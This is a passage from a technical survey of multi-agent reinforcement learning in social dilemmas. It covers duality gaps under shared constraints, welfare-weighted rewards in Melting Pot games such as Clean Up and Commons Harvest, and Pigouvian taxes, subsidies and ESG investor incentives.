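Independent agents do best within the limit if each is bold with probability √0.5, or about 71%. Both are then bold half the time, and the expected reward is about 3.09. But no price makes this policy the best choice. Below a price of 1, the best policy is for both to be bold, and above 1 it is for both to be cautious. At exactly 1, those two policies tie at 3.5, and the 3.09 policy scores less. D is therefore 3.5, P is about 3.09 and the gap is about 0.41.

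A multiplier method could stop with both agents cautious, which is safe but earns slightly less reward than the limit allows. It could just as well stop with both bold, at twice the permitted harm, or keep swinging between the two outcomes. The two polluting agents in the earlier example could also swing between extremes. But their game has no gap, because the agents' rewards and harms add up, so they lose no reward by randomising separately.

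Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain where the gap comes from. Once a penalty replaces the limit, a team always has a best joint policy without randomness, so the agents lose nothing by acting independently. The search over penalties therefore finds the value of the best coordinated policy, which is 3.5 here. Under the actual limit, the agents may need to randomise together to earn that much. The gap is positive exactly when every best joint policy under the limit requires coordinated randomising, which independent agents cannot do.

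Chen and colleagues also bound how far a multiplier method can exceed its limits. The bound shrinks as training goes on, but only down to a floor proportional to the gap. They constructed one game in which the multiplier method always produces policies that break the limit, while a method that updates policies directly, without a multiplier, converges to the best policy. In another game they constructed, the results are reversed. The gap cannot fully explain the failures in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, because MACPO solves a new constrained problem at each update and does not carry a multiplier from one round to the next.

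### When timing can replace a shared coin

Another theorem appears to contradict the counterexample. Khan and Subramanian (2023) state in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* that cooperative teams have strong duality, meaning a gap of zero, even when the agents share no source of randomness. The theorem applies to agents that pursue one objective over an infinite, discounted future, with finitely many actions and bounded costs. Each agent may base its choice on everything it has observed and done so far.

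That last assumption changes what the agents can do. Suppose the cautious-or-bold game repeats forever with a discount factor of 0.99. If both agents are cautious in the first round, bold in the second and keep alternating, the discounted average harm is about 0.4975 and the average reward is about 3.4975. The agents get almost the full value of the shared coin toss by counting rounds. They cannot alternate in the one-shot game, or when their policies see only a state that never changes.

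Khan and Subramanian state their theorem for every discount factor between 0 and 1, which seems too broad. With a discount factor of 0.1, the first round carries 90% of the total weight, so later rounds cannot balance it and the repeated game still has a gap. Timing can replace a shared coin only when later rounds carry enough weight.

In *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, Feng, Dorothy and Fu return to multipliers for potential games. They state that strong duality holds if each agent can bring the harm below the limit on its own, whatever the others do. The cautious-or-bold game meets this condition, since one cautious agent reduces the harm to zero, but it still has a duality gap. The condition therefore can't be sufficient when agents randomise independently. Their algorithm outputs a policy drawn at random from those it produced during training.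 If every agent uses the same draw, it serves as a shared coin, but any one of the policies may still break the limit.

Another approach treats the changing policies as the solution. In *The Lagrangian Method For Solving Constrained Markov Games*, agents solve the game with the current penalty on costs (the Lagrange multiplier), simulate the rewards and costs, and update the penalty. The resulting sequence of policies is a Nash solution that varies over time.

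### Reaching an equilibrium without a multiplier

A more modest aim is a constrained Nash equilibrium, the counterpart in these games of the generalised Nash equilibrium described earlier. Alatur and colleagues find one by changing one agent's policy at a time, starting from a joint policy that meets the limit. In each round, every agent works out its best policy within the limit while the others keep theirs fixed, which is an ordinary single-agent problem. The agent with the largest improvement then adopts its new policy, and the joint policy still meets the limit. The rounds repeat until no agent can gain more than a small amount ε.

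In one experiment, two agents crossed a 4 × 4 grid with a limit of 0.1 on the expected number of collisions. The agents learned to collide once with probability 0.1, which is exactly the limit. One of the policies that solve the multiplier version of the same problem causes a collision every time, which is ten times the limit.

As in the stag hunt, the agents can get stuck. In the cautious-or-bold game, two agents that start out cautious stay cautious and never reach the reward of 3.09, because an agent that becomes bold alone lowers the reward from 3 to 2. The method also needs someone to organise the turns, which is unrealistic for competing firms.

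Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, remove the turns. Each agent observes the shared state, its own action and reward, and a harm signal that is the same for everyone. It never observes the other agents' actions or policies. The algorithm breaks the problem into a series of easier ones through proximal updates, which add a penalty for moving away from the current joint policy. The penalty applies to both the objective and the harm:

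harm of new policy + distance² ÷ 2η + β ≤ d

Here distance is how far the new joint policy is from the current one, η sets the strength of the penalty for moving, and β is a safety margin. If η is small enough, each of these problems has a single best solution, which can be a randomised policy.

The agents solve each problem by switching between two gradients. They all estimate the current harm, and each agent then adjusts its own policy to increase its own reward if the harm is acceptable, or to reduce the harm if it is too high. Both steps also pull the agent back towards its previous policy. No agent needs access to the potential, because when an agent changes only its own policy, the potential and its own return change by the same amount.

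The guarantee requires a starting policy strictly inside the limit and enough room to stay inside it throughout training. The agents still need some coordination, because they must all run the same algorithm and make the same random selection at one step. The theorem also shows only that some round of training produces an approximate equilibrium, not necessarily the last round.

Learning independently under a limit also takes more data. In Jordan and colleagues' analysis, the upper bound on the number of samples grows roughly as 1/ε⁷, compared with 1/ε⁵ in the best earlier results for independent learners without a limit or turn-taking agents with one. Halving ε multiplies the first bound by about 128 and the second by about 32. Jordan and colleagues leave open whether better algorithms could narrow the difference.

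One of the two simulations concerns pollution. Two, four or eight factories each choose between clean, low production, which earns 2, and dirty, high production, which earns 4. If any factory goes dirty, the next state is polluted and every factory pays a tax of 4 there. A factory that expects the others to stay clean can earn 2 more by going dirty, but doing so triggers the tax. If it expects another factory to go dirty, it will pay the tax anyway and may as well earn the extra 2.

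The limit in this simulation enforces a minimum level of production rather than capping pollution. Each clean choice adds 1 to the cost signal, and the expected total must not exceed 12, which restricts how often the agents can choose the clean option. Only the tax discourages pollution. The agents converged to an equilibrium that approximately met the production requirement. This is evidence that independent learners can satisfy a shared limit, but it does not test whether they can keep pollution below a cap.

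The other simulation is closer to a limit on a shared resource. Small electricity producers each decide how many units to sell, from 0 to 4, and additional supply lowers everyone's profit per unit. The limit caps their expected total supply over an episode at 16 units. The producers again settled into an equilibrium, with average supply within the cap.

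## How much weight must agents give one another, and when is it too much?

Designers who add a welfare term to the reward instead of imposing a limit must decide how much weight to give other agents' payoffs. With too little weight, the agents remain in their social dilemma, but too much can make the game harder to learn.

In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis and colleagues study a simple scheme called reward exchange. Each of n agents commits in advance to keep a share s of its own return and to split the rest equally among the others. Agent i then learns from

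R′ᵢ = sRᵢ + ((1 − s)/(n − 1)) × Σ Rⱼ

where the sum covers the other agents. At s = 1 this is a selfish reward. At s = 1/n every agent's return counts equally, which makes it a team reward.

The share s is awkward to compare across groups of different sizes, because a larger group divides whatever an agent gives up among more recipients. The welfare weight is easier to compare. Dividing one coefficient by the other gives

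w = (1 − s)/((n − 1)s)

which is how much another agent's reward counts relative to the agent's own. In a group of seven, an agent that keeps only 25% of its reward has a welfare weight of 0.5, so it still values its own apple twice as much as anyone else's.

A public goods game shows where the threshold for cooperation comes from. Each agent has 1 dollar and can put it into a fund, which multiplies the money by k (more than 1 but less than n) and pays it out equally to everyone. A contribution costs the contributor 1 and returns k/n to each agent, including the contributor. A selfish agent loses 1 − k/n by contributing, so it gives nothing. Under reward exchange the contributor bears only a share s of the cost, while its portions of everybody's gains still add up to k/n. Contributing therefore pays when

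s < k/n

With n = 7 and k = 2, s must be below about 0.29, which corresponds to a welfare weight above about 0.42. With 100 agents and the same multiplier, s must fall below 0.02, but the welfare weight only has to rise to about 0.49. Most of the drop in s comes from having more agents to share with.

Cooperation can also increase in stages as s falls. If the fund triples the first part of each contribution and doubles the rest, agents in a group of seven start to contribute when s drops below 3/7, or about 0.43, but they contribute everything only below 2/7. Willis and colleagues define a game's self-interest level as the largest s at which every agent prefers to cooperate, so a game with a high level needs only a little sharing.

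### Finding the threshold by training

No formula gives the self-interest level of a game in which cooperating takes hundreds of moves, so Willis and colleagues estimated it by training agents. They used games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) sets out the rules of these environments.

Commons Harvest is based on the apple game of Perolat and colleagues. Seven agents pick apples worth 1 each. At every step, an empty spot regrows its apple with a probability of 2.5% if at least three apples remain nearby, 0.5% if two do, 0.1% if one does and 0 if none do. An agent playing alone has no reason to take the last apple in a patch until the episode is nearly over, but an agent in a group does, because another agent may take it first.

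In Clean Up, seven agents also pick apples, but the apples grow only if a nearby river is clean enough. Pollution builds up over time, and the apples stop growing once it reaches 40%. Agents get no reward for cleaning the river.

Each agent had its own network and learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that MAPPO extends to teams. Willis and colleagues began training with a single agent and added the others one at a time, all with selfish rewards. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four kept the apples growing in all five random seeds. With five to seven agents the harvest collapsed, because each agent now bore a smaller share of the harm from overharvesting. The researchers then lowered s in steps, training for 9,000 episodes at each step. This is a demanding test because the agents start with selfish policies and have to abandon behaviour they have already learned.

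These are the groups' total returns around the threshold, with standard deviations across the five seeds:

| Share kept, s | Welfare weight, w | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 ± 171 | 3,646 ± 416 |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 540 ± 45 | 4,173 ± 374 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 510 ± 48 | 4,613 ± 439 |
| 0.22 | 0.60 | 524 ± 30 | 4,289 ± 674 |

The estimated self-interest level is the largest s whose average return is not significantly below the best. It is between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. Each agent must therefore weight another agent's apple at between a third and two fifths of its own in Commons Harvest, and between two fifths and a half in Clean Up.

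The evidence is stronger for Commons Harvest, where the return nearly doubles in one step and results abruptly become consistent across seeds. In Clean Up the return climbs gradually, so the estimate depends on the statistical cut-off. Willis and colleagues counted the return at s = 0.29 as significantly worse (p = 0.06) because their cut-off was 0.1. With the more usual 0.05, the two games would have had the same estimated range.

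More sharing did not keep improving the results. In Clean Up, one of the five seeds became unstable at very low self-interest. In Commons Harvest, seven agents collected less than one agent on its own, even at the best value of s. Sharing had removed the conflict of interest, but the agents still interfered with one another. With an effective team reward, all seven would have earned more if one had used the policy it learned alone while the other six stood idle in an empty corner.

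The threshold also depends on the policies the agents start with. Agents that had first trained alone cooperated even with s slightly above the estimated range, although they took longer to do so. The self-interest level is therefore best read as the amount of sharing needed to get a group out of an established selfish pattern, and a group without that history may need less.

### Externality Mushrooms, a dilemma in name

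Agapiou and colleagues describe Externality Mushrooms as a social dilemma, and its immediate payoffs look like one. Five agents eat mushrooms. A red mushroom gives the eater a reward of 1. A green one gives 2, split among all five agents, so the eater gets 0.4. A blue one gives 3, split among the other four, so the eater gets nothing. (There are also orange mushrooms, which slightly reduce the eater's reward and destroy red ones.) The more a mushroom benefits the group, the less the eater receives. Yet when Willis and colleagues introduced reward exchange, the group's return fell slightly as s decreased.

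The way the mushrooms grow back explains this. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023), eating a red, green or blue mushroom releases three red spores, each with a 25% chance of growing. Eating a green or blue one also releases three green spores, each with a 40% chance. Eating a red mushroom therefore produces 0.75 new ones on average, and eating a green one produces 1.95. If everyone eats only red mushrooms, each generation is a quarter smaller than the last, and one original mushroom provides only about four meals before its line dies out.

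Madhushani and colleagues liken the game to Chicken, in which a player gains by taking the reckless option only if the other player does not. Eating red is the selfish choice while others eat green or blue. When everyone else eats red, a selfish agent does better by eating green, because otherwise the food runs out.

Willis and colleagues go further and conclude that green is generally the better choice even for a purely selfish agent. Eating green makes green mushrooms more common, and the agent then collects a fifth of the value of each one the others eat. To test whether the game was a social dilemma, they mixed policies that ate more green and blue mushrooms (cooperators) with policies that ate fewer (defectors). The group's return was highest when one of the five agents defected. By their definition, a social dilemma requires the group to gain whenever an agent switches from defecting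 to cooperating, so the game as trained is not one. Reward exchange therefore had no conflict of interest to remove, and it probably made the best selfish strategy harder to learn.

Agents can still end up eating red mushrooms until little is left. When all five learned together from the start with PPO, they ate almost nothing but red, although each would have got more reward by switching to green. The benefit of eating green comes many steps later, when others eat the mushrooms that grow from it, and PPO did not learn the connection. Adding players one at a time avoided the problem, because an agent alone on the map gets the full 2 from a green mushroom and only 1 from a red one. A poor result for the group therefore does not by itself show that the agents' interests conflict.

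### When full weight makes learning worse

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, rebuilt these games and several others to run on graphics processors, which made training at least 50 times faster. They then trained PPO agents with five welfare weights, from 0 (individual reward) to 1 (common reward, another name for a team reward). The average group returns in four of the games were:

| Game | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 | w = 1 |
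|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

Common reward beat individual reward in all nine games tested. In Clean Up, however, returns were 46% lower when agents gave one another full weight than when they gave a weight of 0.5. Returns varied a good deal between seeds, but the difference of 810 is more than twice the standard deviation at 0.5, which was 340.

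In Commons Harvest, the largest improvement came between weights of 0.25 and 0.5, and the threshold that Willis and colleagues found lies in that range. Guo and colleagues conclude that the open map requires a common reward because they count a weight as sufficient only if it brings the return within 5% of the best. At a weight of 0.75, the return was 6% below the best, a difference smaller than the spread between seeds.

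The mushroom results are harder to reconcile, because here sharing clearly helped. Guo and colleagues changed some of the rules, including how long an agent must stand still after eating. Training history may matter too. The agents of Willis and colleagues had already learned to eat green mushrooms in small groups before any sharing began, so they had less to learn from reward exchange. For agents without that experience, a large enough welfare weight makes the better mushrooms immediately more rewarding than red ones. At w = 0.5, eating a green mushroom is worth 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.2 to the eater and a blue one is worth 1.5, compared with 1 for a red one. At w = 0.25, red is still worth the most.

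Full weight removes every conflict of interest between the trained agents, so the poor result in Clean Up must come from how they learn. Guo and colleagues attribute it to credit assignment. When an agent's reward includes everyone's apples, its own actions account for only a small part of the changes it observes. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* also acknowledges that rewards with almost no connection to what an agent does are noise that slows its learning.

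A rough calculation shows why a middle weight can work best. Suppose that each of seven agents' rewards varies independently with a variance of 1. At full weight, each agent's learning signal has a variance of 7. At half weight (w = 0.5), the other six agents' rewards each contribute a quarter as much variance, so the total is 2.5. The amount of experience needed to detect an effect is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the effect. An action that earns the agent itself 1, such as picking an apple, is therefore 2.8 times quicker to learn at half weight than at full weight. An action that earns the others 1, such as cleaning, takes about 1.4 times as long to learn, because its effect on the agent's signal is halved.

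Weak credit assignment can also produce "lazy" agents, which collect their share of the team reward without contributing. Unlike a free-rider on an individual reward, which gains by leaving the work to others, a lazy agent would gain by working but has not learned that its work raises the team reward.

### Too many cleaners

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, looked at how the agents divided the work. "Credo" is their name for the mixture of interests that an agent learns from:

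reward = ψ × own reward + φ × team average + ω × average of all agents

where the three weights add up to 1. They put six PPO agents into three teams of two in Clean Up and tried 21 mixtures, with eight seeds for each.

When the agents learned only from the average reward of all six, the mean reward was 230.3. Moving 20% of the weight to each agent's own reward raised it to 305.5, a gain of 33%. In a representative run with full sharing, four agents cleaned the river and only two picked apples. The cleaners received so much reward from the two pickers that they never learned to pick. With some self-interest, two agents cleaned and four picked, which was the most productive division of labour that Radke and colleagues observed.

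The average of all six rewards includes the agent's own, so the better mixture (0.2 for oneself, 0.8 for everyone) gives an agent's own reward a coefficient of 1/3 and each other agent's reward 2/15, which is a welfare weight of 0.4. In Clean Up, the best results came at a weight of 0.4 in this experiment and at 0.5 in the experiments by Willis and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues. This agreement is encouraging, but the weights tested were far apart. Among mixtures of self and system, Radke and colleagues tested no weights between 0.4 and 1.

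Concern for a single partner worked almost as well. With a weight of 0.2 on their own reward, 0.8 on the team average and none on the other two teams, the agents earned 299.4 on average. Two of the three teams split into a cleaner and a picker, so two agents kept the river clean for all six. When the weight on the agent's own reward rose to 0.4, only one team divided the work properly and the mean reward dropped to 249.8, which was still better than full sharing. As in the example of the two polluting agents and a bystander, those left out of the reward benefited by coincidence, in this case because a clean river helps every team.

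Agents do not always learn the behavior their incentives favor. Radke and colleagues also ran a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with 25 agents in five teams. Cooperating lowered an agent's reward by 1 and raised its partner's by 5, and partners were equally likely to come from any team. By their calculation, agents that learned only from their team's average reward should have defected. Instead, almost all of them cooperated, even with members of other teams. Radke and colleagues suspect that success with teammates reinforced cooperation in general, but they did not test this.

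In Gift Refinement, by contrast, agents benefited from more weight than the payoffs imply they need. Agents collect tokens and can either consume them for 1 each or give them away, which triples the number of tokens. The recipient can pass them on and triple them once more. Giving away one token is worth at least 3w to the giver, so any welfare weight above 1/3 should make it better than consuming the token. But in the experiments the return kept rising up to w = 1, where it was 69% higher than at w = 0.5. Guo and colleagues suggest that the temptation to free-ride is particularly strong in this game. The cause may be at least partly a learning problem, since at w = 0.5 a gift is worth only 1.5 to the giver, a small and delayed advantage over consuming the token.

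Restraint can also go too far. Guo and colleagues tested social value orientation, a measure from psychology that expresses the balance between one's own outcome and other people's as an angle, from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic). In their version, an agent keeps its own reward but is penalized when the balance between its reward and the others' average strays from its target angle. On the open Commons Harvest map, agents with a target of 90° left about 38 apples uneaten, compared with 24 for agents with a common reward, but they collected only 255 apples, compared with 420. They held back from apples they could safely have eaten, apparently to leave them for others.

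Madhushani and colleagues use the same name for a different formula, in which they multiply the agent's own reward by the cosine of the angle and the others' average reward by the sine. With five agents, an angle of 45° then gives each other agent a welfare weight of only 0.25, and a weight of 1 requires about 76°. An angle reported in one study is therefore a poor guide to the right setting in another.

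### What agents must know about one another

Every scheme so far makes the strong assumption that each agent can learn from the others' actual rewards. A simulation can easily supply these. Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could exchange part of their profits to discourage overfishing, but each nation would then need reliable figures for the others' profits. Three papers change different parts of this setup.

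*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference*, whose text carries the header of a 2022 conference, keeps the assumption and changes how the rewards combine. Wei and colleagues train two agents on

u = (αRₛᵖ + (1 − α)Rₒᵖ)^(1/p)

where Rₛ is the agent's own future return, Rₒ is the other agent's, α is the weight on its own return, and p controls the preference for equality. At p = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum. Smaller values of p favour equal outcomes. With α = 0.5, returns of 9 and 1 are worth 5 when p = 1 but only 4 when p = 0.5, while returns of 5 and 5 are worth 5 in both cases.

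In a test on a version of Clean Up where half of all cleaning attempts failed, both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs. With a team reward, one agent did all the cleaning in every run, and the total return was 42% lower. The values that worked best in Clean Up, α = 0.3 and p = 0.2, give the other agent's return more than twice the weight of an agent's own. That is well above the best weights in the larger groups, possibly because a single partner adds little noise. Altruism still had a limit, because both rewards and work were divided very unequally when α became extremely small.

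Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, question another assumption, that agents who behave equally well earn the same amount. Many experiments use inequity aversion, which subtracts one penalty from an agent's reward for earning less than the others and another for earning more. Demir and colleagues put ten agents in an apple-picking game where five earned 0.5 per apple and the other five earned 1.5. The low earners were always behind, and under inequity aversion the penalty was so large that they stopped moving. With a social value orientation of 45°, which rewards equality, the low earners used their beams to remove high earners from play because this narrowed the gap.

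Their main remedy is to rescale each agent's recent reward before comparing it with other agents' rewards, so that 0 is the lowest level the agent has had so far and 1 is the highest. With this change, low earners no longer had a reason to attack high earners, and both kinds of agent cooperated more. The rescaling also builds in a moral judgment, because it treats a low earner at its own highest level as no worse off than a high earner at its highest, even if the low earner receives a third as much. A further change lets the designer give a stronger social term to agents whose actions have larger effects, but the designer has to choose those weights by hand.

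Demir and colleagues also drop the requirement that every agent know everyone's rewards at all times. Each agent learns how the neighbours it can see are doing, and those neighbours share their latest estimates for agents it can't see. This worked about as well as full information. The method still requires agents to see a neighbour's reward or receive an honest report of it, which competing companies would have little reason to provide.

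*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) trains agents without any access to one another's rewards. During training, each agent sees what the others observed and did, but only its own reward. It learns to predict that reward from its own experience, then uses the same predictor to estimate the others' rewards. For example, an agent that has learned that eating an apple gives a reward of 1 will estimate a reward of 1 for any other agent that eats one. These estimates replace the true rewards in a standard social term. In the main experiments, every agent receives the same reward for the same event, so an agent that predicts its own reward well can also predict the others' rewards well.

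In Clean Up with five agents, the largest harvest, 1,530 apples, came from agents that saw the others' true rewards and valued their success. But the poorest agent earned nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents that estimated the others' rewards collected about 12% fewer apples, but each got roughly a fifth of the apples and did roughly a fifth of the cleaning. These agents also collected more apples than inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards.

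Much of the improvement probably came from forecasting, so this result doesn't show that agents do better when they know less. The successful version also estimated what another agent was likely to earn next, whereas the agents with true rewards judged one another only by past earnings. An agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor by that measure, even though apples are about to grow for it, so agents that strongly dislike being ahead stop eating. The forecast corrects this mistake.

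When each agent could see only a 15 × 15 window of the map, inequity-averse agents stopped cooperating because they wrongly forecast the prospects of agents in places they could not see well. Another version, which uses the forecasts to adjust how strongly each action is reinforced but leaves the reward unchanged, continued to work. In Commons Harvest, access to the true rewards gave the highest total return even when agents could see the whole map, but one agent got nearly all the additional apples.

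Mohamed and colleagues also tested agents that value apples differently. Two of the five agents in Clean Up earned 2 per apple while the others earned 1, so each agent's estimate was wrong for any agent that valued apples differently. The poorest agent still did better than under true rewards, and the total return was similar. But the two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others did, even when the others could see exactly how much those two valued an apple.

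## Can agents be charged or paid to reduce pollution?

A designer can also leave agents entirely selfish and change what their actions cost them. The classic way is a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, which charges whoever causes an external cost an amount equal to the harm. In the earlier two-agent example, a dirty action brings the agent 8 and costs others 5 (1 for the other agent and 4 for the bystander). A clean action brings 5 and costs others nothing. After the tax, the two actions are worth:

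dirty: 8 − 5 = 3
clean: 5 − 0 = 5

A selfish agent that is charged for the harm it causes chooses the clean action, without needing to know who would have been harmed. The charge depends on the harm, unlike the multiplier in constrained training, which depends on a limit.

Ng and colleagues work through a case with two oil refineries. Each earns $0.20 per litre of fuel and can make up to 100 million litres a day, but the second emits twice as much greenhouse gas as the first at the same output. If pollution is free, both run at full capacity and together emit 302,664 tons a day. If they must pay $190 per ton, the assumed cost of the harm, the most profitable output falls to about 63 million litres for the first and 51 million for the second, and emissions drop to a little over 28,000 tons. Counting the harm, the charge turns a net loss of about $17.5 million a day into a net gain of about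 $17 million. The authority that sets the charge needs to know only the emissions and the harm per ton, not the refineries' profits.

### A planner that learns what to charge

In a game like Clean Up, where apples grow only if agents clean the river, nobody knows in advance what harm each action does. Hua and colleagues therefore train another agent, the tax planner, to set the charges. They call the method LOPT (Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax).

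They start from the measure of externality described earlier, the shortfall from the group's best attainable total. This shortfall is too small to use directly as a tax. A dirty action that gains the agent 3 and makes others lose 5 lowers the total by only 2, so a tax of 2 would still leave the agent 1 better off for polluting. A Pigouvian tax must equal the others' whole loss of 5, without subtracting the polluter's gain.

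The planner avoids this problem because it never calculates the shortfall. It is a reinforcement learning agent whose reward is the sum of the other agents' original rewards, and it finds useful tax rates by trial and error. Each step of the game works as follows:

1. The planner observes the state of the game, every agent's action and reward, and the balance of a "bank" that holds unspent taxes.
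2. It sets a tax rate θᵢ and an allowance rate δᵢ for each agent, and decides how much of the bank's money to pay out.
3. Agent i's reward changes from rᵢ to rᵢ − θᵢrᵢ + δᵢ × Σ θⱼrⱼ, where the sum is the tax collected from all the agents. Money from the bank can add to the allowances.
4. The agents learn from these adjusted rewards, while the planner learns from the original total. A penalty discourages the planner from letting taxes and allowances get out of balance.

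Suppose a harvester earns 10 and a cleaner earns nothing. If the planner taxes the harvester at 40% and gives the cleaner the whole allowance, they end up with 6 and 4. The reward exchange scheme from the previous section works much like a flat tax, with the same rate for everyone at every step. LOPT can pay the cleaner more than the others, and the bank lets it do so while the cleaner is working, even if nobody is picking apples. This should make credit assignment easier.

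Under a percentage tax, an agent that earns nothing at a given step pays nothing, however much harm it does, so the planner can penalize it only by withholding its allowance. Hua and colleagues prove that suitable rates always exist if the other agents count as part of the environment. But their proof sets the rate to the externality divided by the agent's reward, which is undefined when the reward is zero.

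The first test was Escape Room, in which one agent can leave through a door only while others hold a lever. The agent that leaves gets 10, and an agent loses 1 for any other change of position. The best possible total is 9 with two agents, and 8 with three agents if two must hold the lever. (Hua and colleagues give these figures the other way round.) Selfish agents trained with a basic policy-gradient method got negative totals. Agents that could also give rewards to one another sometimes opened the door. In a more advanced method called LIO, agents learn whom to give some of their own rewards. Their total came close to the best possible but kept fluctuating. LOPT quickly reached the best total in both versions.

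The planner paid the agents at the lever and heavily taxed the agent that left. With two agents, a payment of more than 1 makes holding the lever worthwhile, and a payment of 5.5 makes the two jobs equally attractive.

In Clean Up, agents trained with LOPT earned a higher total reward than those trained with any other method, in every setting tested. Hua and colleagues show this in learning curves but don't list final scores. The two-agent comparison included PPO, LIO, inequity aversion, MOA (which rewards agents for influencing one another) and SCM (which adds a reward for curiosity). The five-agent comparison used a larger map and included only PPO, MOA and SCM. In an example run, the five agents divided into cleaners, harvesters and part-timers.

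None of these comparisons included agents trained on a team reward or an intermediate welfare weight, so the experiments don't show how much LOPT gains from charging different agents different rates. Either comparison would have been easy to add, because the planner already receives everyone's rewards.

The planner learns from a team reward, so it has no incentive to protect outsiders. In the two-agent example, it would let both agents keep choosing the dirty action.

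### Paying one polluter to clean up

The bystander can instead pay the polluter to pollute less. In the two-agent example, an agent gives up 3 by choosing the clean action, and each dirty action harms the bystander by 4. If the bystander paid the agent between 3 and 4 for each clean action, both would be better off.

Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, simulates a payment of this kind. One agent moves along a line and benefits from reaching a goal quickly. It learns by Q-learning, a simple method that estimates the long-term value of each action in each state. A fast action pollutes heavily and a slow one moderately, while a detour leaves the agent worse off but removes pollution that has already built up. The pollution harms a second party, called the principal, at every step and again at the end.

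Without a payment, the agent overwhelmingly chose the fast action. The principal then offered a fixed subsidy for each detour, set to cover the agent's cost. The agent took more detours early in each episode, less pollution remained at the end, and the combined reward of agent and principal rose. The subsidy only transfers reward from the principal to the agent, so the increase came entirely from the change in behaviour. Helou plots these effects but doesn't give their sizes.

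The simulation has only one learner and one principal, so it doesn't test a population of polluters. Several agents might each leave the detour to the others, and the subsidy needed to get one of them to take it could change as the rest learned. The principal doesn't learn, because Helou fixed the subsidy in advance to match the agent's cost.

Helou's theory covers a principal that has to discover the right payments. For each action in each state, the principal offers an amount over a batch of episodes, observes how often the agent takes the action, and raises or lowers the offer. If the agent expects 10 from its preferred action and 7 from the detour, the offers converge on 3. The principal then uses these payments to steer the agent towards the outcome that is best for both. Helou proves that average welfare approaches the best possible level over time if the agent learns well enough and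 every state comes up often enough. The simulation didn't include this procedure.

### Investors who pay for green conduct

Hou, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *InvestESG*, simulate an economy in which no planner sets a price and investors decide whether to reward green conduct. Five companies start with $10 trillion each and three investors with $16 trillion each, and the simulation runs for 100 years from 2021. Every year, each investor chooses which companies to hold and splits its money equally among them. Each company decides what shares of its capital to spend on three things:

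- Mitigation lowers the climate risk that all the companies face.
- Resilience reduces only the company's own losses from climate disasters.
- Greenwashing makes the company look green without reducing anyone's risk.

Capital grows by 10% a year, minus losses from extreme heat, heavy rain and drought. The chance of at least one such event in a year starts at 0.48 and reaches 0.97 by 2100 if nobody mitigates. The probability of each type of event in year t is

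P = μt/(1 + λU) + P₀

where P₀ is its starting probability, μ is how fast it grows without mitigation, U is everyone's total spending on mitigation so far, and λ is how effective that spending is.

Companies are rewarded only for profit. Investors are rewarded for their percentage return plus their green preference times the average ESG (environmental, social and governance) score of the companies they hold. A company's score is the share of its capital spent on mitigation plus β times the share spent on greenwashing. Because β is greater than 1, spending on greenwashing raises the score more than the same spending on mitigation. Investors pay companies in capital, which the companies can use to earn more profit.

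Hou and colleagues first compared fixed strategies. When investors cared only about returns, a company always did better by spending nothing on mitigation than by spending 0.5% of its capital on it each year. When all three investors cared only about ESG scores, a company always did better by mitigating. Greenwashing brought the dilemma back, because at β = 2, spending 0.3% of capital on greenwashing adds as much to the score as spending 0.6% on mitigation.

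Each company and investor then trained its own network with PPO, using three random seeds. When companies could only mitigate, publishing ESG scores made little difference if investors cared only about returns. As the investors' green preference rose from 0.5 to 1 and then to 10, mitigation and total wealth increased and final climate risk fell. When one investor was profit-driven and two had a green preference of 10, one company specialised in mitigation and attracted the green investors' money. Simulations with 25 companies and 25 investors gave similar results.

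The companies also mitigated more when they could see the climate risk and past disasters, even with no investors in the simulation. The final risk fell to about 0.7, roughly the level reached with a green preference of 1. Some of the original shortfall in mitigation was therefore probably a learning problem, not a conflict of interest.

Companies spent far more on resilience than on mitigation, but resilience still slightly raised the total spent on mitigation, because companies that lost less to disasters had more capital to spend.

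Greenwashing did less damage than one would expect from the fixed strategies. The learning companies tried it and soon gave it up, even at β = 20. Hou and colleagues suggest that the investors had not yet learned to respond to ESG scores, so greenwashing cost money and brought nothing in return. This makes the result fragile, because investors who already followed the scores might have rewarded greenwashing from the start. Companies greenwashed more when the damage from each disaster was random.

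### When mitigation is a social dilemma

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, published in February 2026, argues that InvestESG is a social dilemma only when mitigation is moderately effective. Suppose there are five companies, and each dollar one of them spends on mitigation saves every company, including itself, x dollars. If x is below 0.2, mitigation costs the group more than it saves. If x is above 1, a selfish company gains by mitigating on its own. If x is between 0.2 and 1, mitigation saves the group money but loses money for the company that pays for it. The paper proves that such a dilemma exists in a simplified InvestESG, in which investors never move their money and no company has mitigated before.

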